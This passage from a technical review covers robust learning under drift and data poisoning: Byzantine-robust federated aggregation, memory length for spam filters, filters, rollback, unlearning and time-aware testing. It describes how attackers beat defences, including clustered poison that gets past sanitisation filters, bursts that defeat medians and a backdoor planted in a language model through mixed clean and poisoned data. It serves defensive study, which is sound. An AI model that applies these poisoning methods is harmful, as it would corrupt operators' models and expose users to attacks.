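4. If g_J and g_{J−1} are further apart than honest noise would explain, it uses g_0 alone. It does the same if 2^J exceeds the total number of rounds T.

The factor 2^J in step 3 cancels the probability of drawing J. On average, the update is therefore g_0 + (g_1 − g_0) + (g_2 − g_1) + …, which leaves only the last and most accurate estimate, based on up to about T proposals per participant. An attacker can bias the average update only by an amount of order 1/√T. The average number of proposals per participant per round grows only with log T and is at most about 16 for 1,000 rounds.

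Only the model carries over to the next round, so switches between rounds do no harm, even if a different pair of companies is bad in every round. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because here the bad set stays the same while each company makes its several proposals within a round.

DynaBRO's guarantee depends on how many rounds contain a switch in which participants the attacker controls. If no more than about √T of the T rounds do, or 1,000 in a million, DynaBRO converges about as fast as the best methods for a fixed set of attacker-controlled participants. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds with a switch, but it still approaches zero if the fraction of such rounds does. If an attacker switched after every 20 proposals, about a fifth of all rounds would contain a switch, and the guarantee would fail.

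The bound does not predict the size of the error well. With ten participants, two of them bad, 1,000 such rounds in a million add more than 25·V² to the bound on the average squared slope of the loss, where V is the largest possible noise in a single proposal. The proof also assumes that the noise has a known limit, that bad participants are always a minority and that all participants draw their data from the same distribution.

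Dorfman and colleagues tested DynaBRO on handwritten digits with 17 participants, eight of them bad, and drew a new bad group every K rounds. Its accuracy hardly changed as K fell from 100 to 5. Momentum with a memory of about 100 rounds failed at K = 100, but momentum with a memory of about ten rounds still did well at K = 20. A second test used small photographs, and participants turned bad at random for a limited time. Momentum did slightly better when few were bad at once, and DynaBRO did much better when many were. Both tests left out the check in step 4, so they don't show how well that check works.

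### Rounds with a bad majority

No later work appears to have refuted the theorem or raised its limit on switches. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have mostly dealt with a different source of change, the fact that only some participants take part in each round. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are permanently bad and the server picks ten at random each time. In any one round, the chance that at least six of the ten are bad is about 0.4 per cent, but the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 98 per cent. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 15 per cent of participants are bad, only 2 per cent take part at a time, and more than 21 per cent of rounds could exceed the safe limit.

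The server can wait until it has enough updates, or it can limit how far any one round moves the model. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes a third option, in which the server stores the last running average from every participant and combines the stored values with the new ones, so it always works with all 100 participants, of whom 20 are bad. In the paper's experiments, where 20 per cent of participants were bad and 10 per cent took part in each round, this method was the most accurate of those compared.

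This defence also assumes that the attacker controls a fixed set of participants. If the attacker switched to different ones, the server would keep using false values from participants who had since recovered, until they were picked again. With 10 per cent of participants taking part in each round, that would take ten rounds on average.

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov et al., 2025) allows the set of attackers to change every round and even to be a majority. Its methods require at least one honest participant and a small trusted dataset on the server. The server tests each proposal on the trusted data and ignores those that don't reduce the loss. One method, BANT, also keeps a record of how useful each participant has been, so an unlucky round does less harm to honest participants, but attackers keep some of the trust they earned earlier. Another, AutoBANT, recalculates the participants'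 weights from scratch each round.

Molodtsov and colleagues trained a detector of heart rhythm disorders on data from five hospitals, with 100 public recordings as the trusted data. When 80 per cent of participants sent reversed updates, BANT had an F1 score of 0.68 and AutoBANT 0.69 for one disorder, while none of nine existing methods exceeded 0.13. But forgetting wasn't always better, since BANT scored 0.78 and AutoBANT only 0.28 when 60 per cent of participants used false labels.

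### Honest participants with unusual data

So far, the companies' honest proposals have differed only by chance. Suppose instead that two of them open offices in Brazil and start to receive invoices in Portuguese. They propose raising the weight of "fatura", the Portuguese word for invoice, by 1. The other eight never see the word and propose 0. The server can explain these ten numbers in two ways:

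- The two companies are bad and want to get Portuguese spam through. The honest average is 0.
- The two companies are honest, and two of the other eight are bad but copy the majority. The honest proposals are then two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25.

A rule that returns 0 is right in the first case but suppresses a real change in the second. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives the general limit, which Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023. If b of the n participants are bad, no rule can guarantee a squared error below b/(n − 2b) times the variance of the honest proposals. With two bad participants out of ten, this factor is 1/3, and the example matches the limit exactly, with a squared error of 0.0625 and a variance of 0.1875. With four bad participants, the factor rises to 2.

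A longer record can make matters worse, because momentum removes chance differences but not lasting ones. The two companies therefore stand out more each week, just as the fixed attackers did. According to *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), differences in data make participants' running averages drift apart, which weakens or even breaks robust aggregation. If new kinds of mail reach one company after another, the honest outliers also change over time, and the pattern resembles a moving attacker.

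Robust rules can discard rare data even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. With each of three common rules, including the median, the model learned only the two largest of the ten classes, so its accuracy stopped at 75 per cent.

Reputation scores can also be too high for malicious participants. In simulations reported in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), one defence left malicious participants with reputations of up to about 0.85 when participants' data differed, while another kept them near zero.

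Trusted data let the server tell honest companies from attackers only if they include the new kind of mail. If the server's sample contains no Portuguese, raising the weight of "fatura" doesn't reduce the loss on that sample, and BANT may ignore both honest companies. The guarantees of Molodtsov and colleagues therefore include an error that grows with the differences between participants and doesn't shrink with more rounds. Dorfman and colleagues leave the case where participants' data differ as an open problem.

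In online learning, such errors accumulate. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) proves that online gradient descent with a range of robust rules can have regret that grows linearly with T when the environment can choose the losses freely. With momentum, regret grows more slowly than T, but only if honest participants' losses are random draws from one fixed distribution. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) finds the same linear growth for dynamic regret in a related problem where participants with different data share a limited resource.

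## How fast a learner should adapt, and how to test it

How well momentum coped with attackers who moved between participants depended on the length of the learner's memory. The operator of a single spam filter also has to choose a memory length, and the best choice depends on how fast the data drift, how noisy they are and how much of the data an attacker controls.

### Choosing the length of memory

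The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a filter estimates the average length of valid emails, in thousands of characters, by averaging the last w of them. Its error has up to three parts:

- *Lag.* The true average rises by v per email. The emails in the window are about w/2 emails old on average, so the estimate trails the truth by about vw/2.
- *Noise.* Individual lengths vary with a standard deviation of s, so an average of w lengths is typically off by s/√w.
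- *Poison.* An attacker falsifies m of the lengths in the window and shifts each by at most B, which moves the average by at most mB/w.

If all three errors point the same way, the total is about

vw/2 + s/√w + mB/w.

Let v = 0.001, s = 1 and B = 2. Valid emails get one character longer with each email, and a false item can be off by 2,000 characters. Without an attack, the best window is (s/v)^(2/3) = 100 emails, and the error is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to 25 emails and the error would double.

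An attacker who gets 20 false items into a window of 100 adds 0.4 to the error. The same 20 items do less harm in a longer window, so the best length rises to about 310, with a total error of about 0.34. If the attacker instead supplies 5 per cent of any window, the false items add 0.1 to the error at every length, so the best length stays at about 100, with a total error of 0.25.

| Window w | Error, no attack | Error, 20 false items | Error, 5% false items |
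|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 310 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Slower learning helps against an attacker who can insert a fixed number of false items, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the data. Against the second, an operator has to reduce either the attacker's share or the effect of each item.

Kloft and Laskov prove a similar result for their detector, which averages network traffic and accepts items within a distance r of the average. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic, the expected shift in the average never exceeds rν/(1 − ν), whatever the window length. For ν = 5 per cent, this limit is about 0.053r. A longer window only delays the shift, which reaches half of its maximum after about 730 items with a window of 1,000 and about 7,300 with a window of 10,000.

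Operators rarely know v. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a method that chooses the window without estimating the drift:

1. Start with the most recent observation, so r = 1.
2. Compare the average of the latest r observations with that of the latest 2r.
3. If they differ by no more than four times a bound on the noise, double r and repeat.
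4. Otherwise, stop and use the latest r observations.

The method also works for whole families of classifiers, where it compares the averages of many functions at once. Its error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee for any window, apart from a tiny logarithmic term. In the email example, with s/√r as the noise bound and ignoring chance, it stops at 512 emails, where the error is 0.30, twice the minimum.

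The proof doesn't account for attackers, who can exploit the stopping rule. Suppose the latest 30 emails are false and each is 2,000 characters too long. The averages of the latest 32 and the latest 64 emails then differ by about 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.71, so the method stops at 32. Since 30 of the 32 emails in that window are false, the estimate is off by about 1.9. The same 30 emails would shift the average of a 512-email window by only 0.12.

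### Robust averages and filters

Several defences described earlier act on one of the three error terms. Restarting at regular intervals limits the lag, and the robust drift detector helps to decide when to forget. The widened confidence intervals allow for poison, since their margin C/N is mB/w in other symbols. Six further responses are common in practice:

| Response | Poison | Lag | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
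| Median or trimmed mean | Lower | Unchanged | Usually higher |
| Delayed updates | Lower if the wait exposes false items | Higher | Unchanged |
| Trusted labels | Lower | Higher if labels are slow | Higher if labels are few |
| Frozen reference model | Lower | Higher if it blocks real changes | Unchanged |
| Rollback | Lower if the saved model is clean | Higher | Unchanged |
| Several memories | Lower during bursts | Lower at other times | Depends on the memory in use |

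A trimmed mean discards a set share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, while the median uses only the middle of the ordered values. Suppose genuine lengths follow a bell curve and 5 of the 100 emails in the window are false. However extreme the false values are, they can shift the median by only about 0.07, but the median's noise is about 0.125, compared with 0.1 for the mean. The median's total error is 0.24, hardly better than the mean's 0.25. If B were 100, the mean's error would be more than 5, while the median's would still be 0.24. Robust averages are most useful when nothing else limits the size of a false value.

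The guarantees for such averages can hold even when the attacker inspects the whole sample before choosing which values to replace, as in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025). *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) points out that this is worse than random replacement, because the attacker can pick which genuine values to remove.

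An attacker can defeat the median by concentrating false items in a short period. Twenty false items are a minority in a window of 100 but a majority in a window of 30, where the attacker can use them to move the median arbitrarily far. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) rules this out by assuming that the attacker controls at most a fixed share of every sufficiently long run of consecutive observations. A limit on the average share over a year would still allow the attacker to concentrate false items in this way.

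When data has many features, defenders often remove unusual training examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests five such filters, including ones that discard examples far from their class average or their nearest neighbours. The attacker places false examples in a few tight clusters, so that each has close neighbours, and keeps them within the filters' limits. On a collection of Enron emails, adding false examples equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 per cent despite the filters. The attacker knew the clean training data and the test data, which a real spammer would not. Stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single example, could even make the classifier more vulnerable.

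Filters do better if the defender sets their limits using data the attacker can't tamper with. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* tested three filters on four datasets, with 10 per cent of the stream coming from the attacker. The "slab" filter, which measures how far an example lies from its class average along the line between the two class averages, worked best. Koh and colleagues had also included this filter, but their defender calculated the averages from poisoned data.

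Strict filters also slow down learning, because they discard genuine examples. The error rate was mostly lowest when the limits kept 70 or 90 per cent of the clean examples. How much damage gets through depends on how quickly clean data can repair it. The same study gives two theoretical examples in which the attacker adds one false example for every ten clean ones and the filter limits only the size of an example:

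- With a single feature, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10 per cent of clean examples.
- With 10,000 features, of which each clean example shows only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

### Waiting and checking

An operator can wait for d more emails before letting the filter learn from new data, hoping that user complaints will expose false items in the meantime. The wait adds vd to the lag. If it exposes 15 of the 20 false items, the best error, not counting the delay, falls from 0.34 to 0.22. In the email example, a delay of fewer than about 120 emails is then worthwhile.

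The operator can also delay verdicts. *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (2020) describes a system that holds suspicious emails in a separate folder until the filters have had time to update, because most missed spam is detectable shortly after an update. This protects users from new spam templates without changing what the filter learns.

A patient attacker defeats both kinds of delay by behaving well for longer than the wait. For example, false reporters can file correct reports until the provider trusts their accounts. Delayed updates also help a prober who changes templates faster than the filter updates.

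Trusted labels prevent false reports from affecting the items that reviewers check. But an attacker may still choose which emails enter the training data, as in the dictionary attack, where every label was true. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* analyses an attacker who supplies inputs that a trusted annotator then labels. The attack can be fast if correctly labelled inputs can move the model straight towards the attacker's target, and it is impossible if all of them move the model away from the target.

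Trusted labels are also scarce. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) identifies the effort of labelling as the main obstacle to regular retraining, since experts have to take malware apart by hand or run it in an isolated environment. Once they have new labels, operators either train a new model on all available data or continue training the old one on the new labels. Earlier work found that neither method works well with few labels.

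### Reference models and rollback

A frozen reference model is a copy that the operator trusts and no longer updates. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) uses this idea for spam filters. The operator first builds models of spam and valid mail from clean data, then uses them to judge each new batch of emails labelled as spam. A batch may contain real spam, attack emails or both.

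Comparing the model with a frozen copy can reveal a slow attack that a comparison with last week's model would miss, because many small shifts add up, but so does genuine drift. In the email example, the true average is 0.5 away from the frozen average after 500 emails, which is as far as 25 false items can move the average of a window of 100. The check blocks correct updates unless the operator allows for that much drift, and an attacker can then defeat it by pushing the model in the expected direction and staying within the allowance.

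Rollback means returning to an earlier model once damage becomes visible. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that reloads a safe state and stops updating if its false alarms exceed a limit α. This closes a gap in their first bound, which assumes that the detector accepts all genuine traffic. In reality, an attacker who shifts the average causes the detector to reject some genuine items, and the attacker's share of the accepted ones then grows. With the limit in place, the expected shift is at most

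(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

times r. For ν = 5 per cent and α = 1 per cent, this is about 0.063r.

Rollback fails if an attacker poisons the data before the operator saves the safe state, because the saved model is already bad. An attacker could also trigger false alarms on purpose, so that each rollback discards what the learner had learned from genuine changes. This keeps the model out of date without teaching it anything false.

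The operator also has to remove the poison from the stored data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considers the case where the operator can identify only part of it. Retraining from scratch then fails because the poison left in the data puts the backdoor into the new model as well. The paper instead uses machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of certain data. Its method lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for the method it builds on.

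Unlearning is unreliable even when the operator knows every poisoned example. *MUBox* (2025) found that its success varied considerably with the type of attack, and one method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of examples with false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can also make some unlearning methods much slower by submitting specially chosen data and later asking the operator to delete it.

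### Several memories at once

An operator who doesn't know when an attack will come can run several models with windows of different lengths. In the email example, a model with a window of 100 items has an error of 0.15 in quiet periods and 0.55 when the window contains 20 false items. With a window of 310, the errors are 0.21 and 0.34. An operator who always used the better model would have an error of 0.15 in quiet periods and 0.34 when the windows contain the false items.

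It is hard to know which model to use because a real jump and a burst of false items both move the short-memory model first. If the true average suddenly rises by 1, the long-memory model is still off by about 0.68 after 100 emails, so the operator should use the short-memory model. If false items caused the apparent jump, the operator should use the long-memory model. An attacker who falsifies the feedback used to compare the models can make the worse one look better, and one who alternates between attacking and waiting can exploit slow switching between the models. A few trusted labels may be enough to choose between two models even when they are too few to train one.

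### When clean data strengthen poison

The term mB/w assumes that clean data dilute poison, which is true of an average but not of every model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clean data can create a backdoor from poisoned data that have little effect on their own. The clean examples must resemble the poisoned ones but lack their trigger.

Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model to answer in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A model trained on the combined set answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never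 otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 59 per cent with 30 per cent of the lists poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned. A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". After training, adding the patch to other digits made the classifier read them as "7" 10 per cent of the time. This rose to 60 per cent when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch.

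Their explanation is that the poisoned data leave the cause of the behaviour ambiguous. Every poisoned list combines a task (continuing a series of numbers) with a trigger (the name Michael), and training tends to link the behaviour to the task because it is the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions don't involve the task, so nothing happens. Clean lists show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

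L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent training's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely similar clean ones. Any amount of unrelated data leaves L at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays below 0.07 however many clean ones there are.

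The experiments support most of this. Removing the names from the lists reduced the rate of German answers to zero in all nine settings, and so did replacing the clean lists with general instructions. But enough poison could work without clean data, which the formula doesn't predict. At very low shares of poison, more clean data weakened the effect again. Apart from the digit classifier, the evidence comes from two small language models and specially constructed data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

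Other attacks depend on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that only the share mattered, with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An operator therefore can't assume that a longer memory makes poison harmless. Testing a suspicious batch alone is also not enough, and the operator should repeat the test after mixing the batch with the ordinary data the learner will train on.

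### Tests that respect time

To choose a memory or a defence, an operator needs a test that resembles later use. Kan and colleagues require that the data be split by date, to keep future malware out of the training data, that the proportion of malware be realistic, and that the malicious and harmless examples in each test period come from the same dates. If the dates differ, the classifier may separate old apps from new ones, for example by the version of Android's interfaces they use. This can lower a classifier's score as well as raise it. The Drebin detector's F1 score was 0.30 when the malware and harmless apps came from different periods, compared with 0.47 in a sound test.

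A higher proportion of malware in the test data raises a detector's F1 score, even if the detector hasn't changed, because a larger share of its alarms are correct. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of malware and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of harmless files. Its F1 score is 0.88 if half of the files are malware, 0.81 if 10 per cent are, and 0.55 if there is one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses a test set that is half malware, so its plan includes repeating the measurements at lower proportions, including 1 to 55.

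The same plan reserves the last weeks of the training period for setting thresholds and never uses test weeks for this. A spam filter's operator should choose the window length the same way. Otherwise the operator could pick a length that happens to suit the drift in the test data, which nobody could have known in advance.

Results also need to show how performance changes over time. Kan and colleagues summarise a series of monthly scores by the area under their curve, which they call AUT:

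AUT = [(P_1 + P_2)/2 + (P_2 + P_3)/2 + … + (P_{N−1} + P_N)/2] / (N − 1),

where P_k is the score in month k and N is the number of months. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6, but so do three scores of 0.6. Over four years, Drebin and a neural network using the same features had almost the same AUT for F1, at 0.50 and 0.49. The network did better in the second year (0.55 against 0.51) and worse in the third (0.35 against 0.39). In the last three months, both fell below 0.15. An attacker who needs only one bad month would care about that low point, so the monthly scores belong in the results too.

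Testing from a single starting date can also give misleading results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) trained detectors on different years and tested each on later ones. On one of its two datasets, every detector did much worse in one pair of years than in the next, which the paper calls "temporal luck". It proposes averaging the AUT over several starting dates, so that a method doesn't win merely because its test began in an easy period.

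Finally, the results should state what each update costs. Kan and colleagues compared several ways to keep the two detectors current over 48 months:

| Method | Apps for experts to check | AUT, Drebin | AUT, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 25% each month | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
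| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Hold back doubtful apps, no updates | 29,391 (Drebin) or 35,127 (network) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling a few items achieved more than quarantining many. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day, or about 117,000 over the four years. That is enough for the 25 per cent option but not for labelling everything. The need for updates varies between fields. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks without updates, though that may be too short a time for much drift to appear.

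### Letting the attacker adapt to the defence

Even a sound split of the data by date doesn't test a defence against attackers who respond to it. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tested got past their filters, but attacks designed for those filters did. Testing only the existing attacks would have made the filters look safer than they were. The attacker in a test should therefore know the complete defence, including its update schedule, any delay and the conditions for a rollback.

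One way to combine this with data in time order is as follows:

1. Train the learner on the earliest period.
2. Let the simulated attacker study the current model and defence, then choose evasive inputs or false training data within a stated budget.
3. Measure errors on the next period's genuine data and on the attacker's inputs.
4. Let the learner update by its normal rules, and return to step 2 with the new model.
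5. Repeat the whole sequence without the attacker.

A run without an attacker shows how much the defence alone reduces accuracy. To compare learners, the operator should restart the same attacker against each one instead of replaying recorded attacks. The operator should also test the attacker's budget both as a fixed number of false items and as a fixed share of the data, since a long memory can protect the learner very well in the first test and not at all in the second. If the learner withstands the attack, the operator can raise the budget until the learner fails, and compare that budget with the number of accounts a real spammer could plausibly control.
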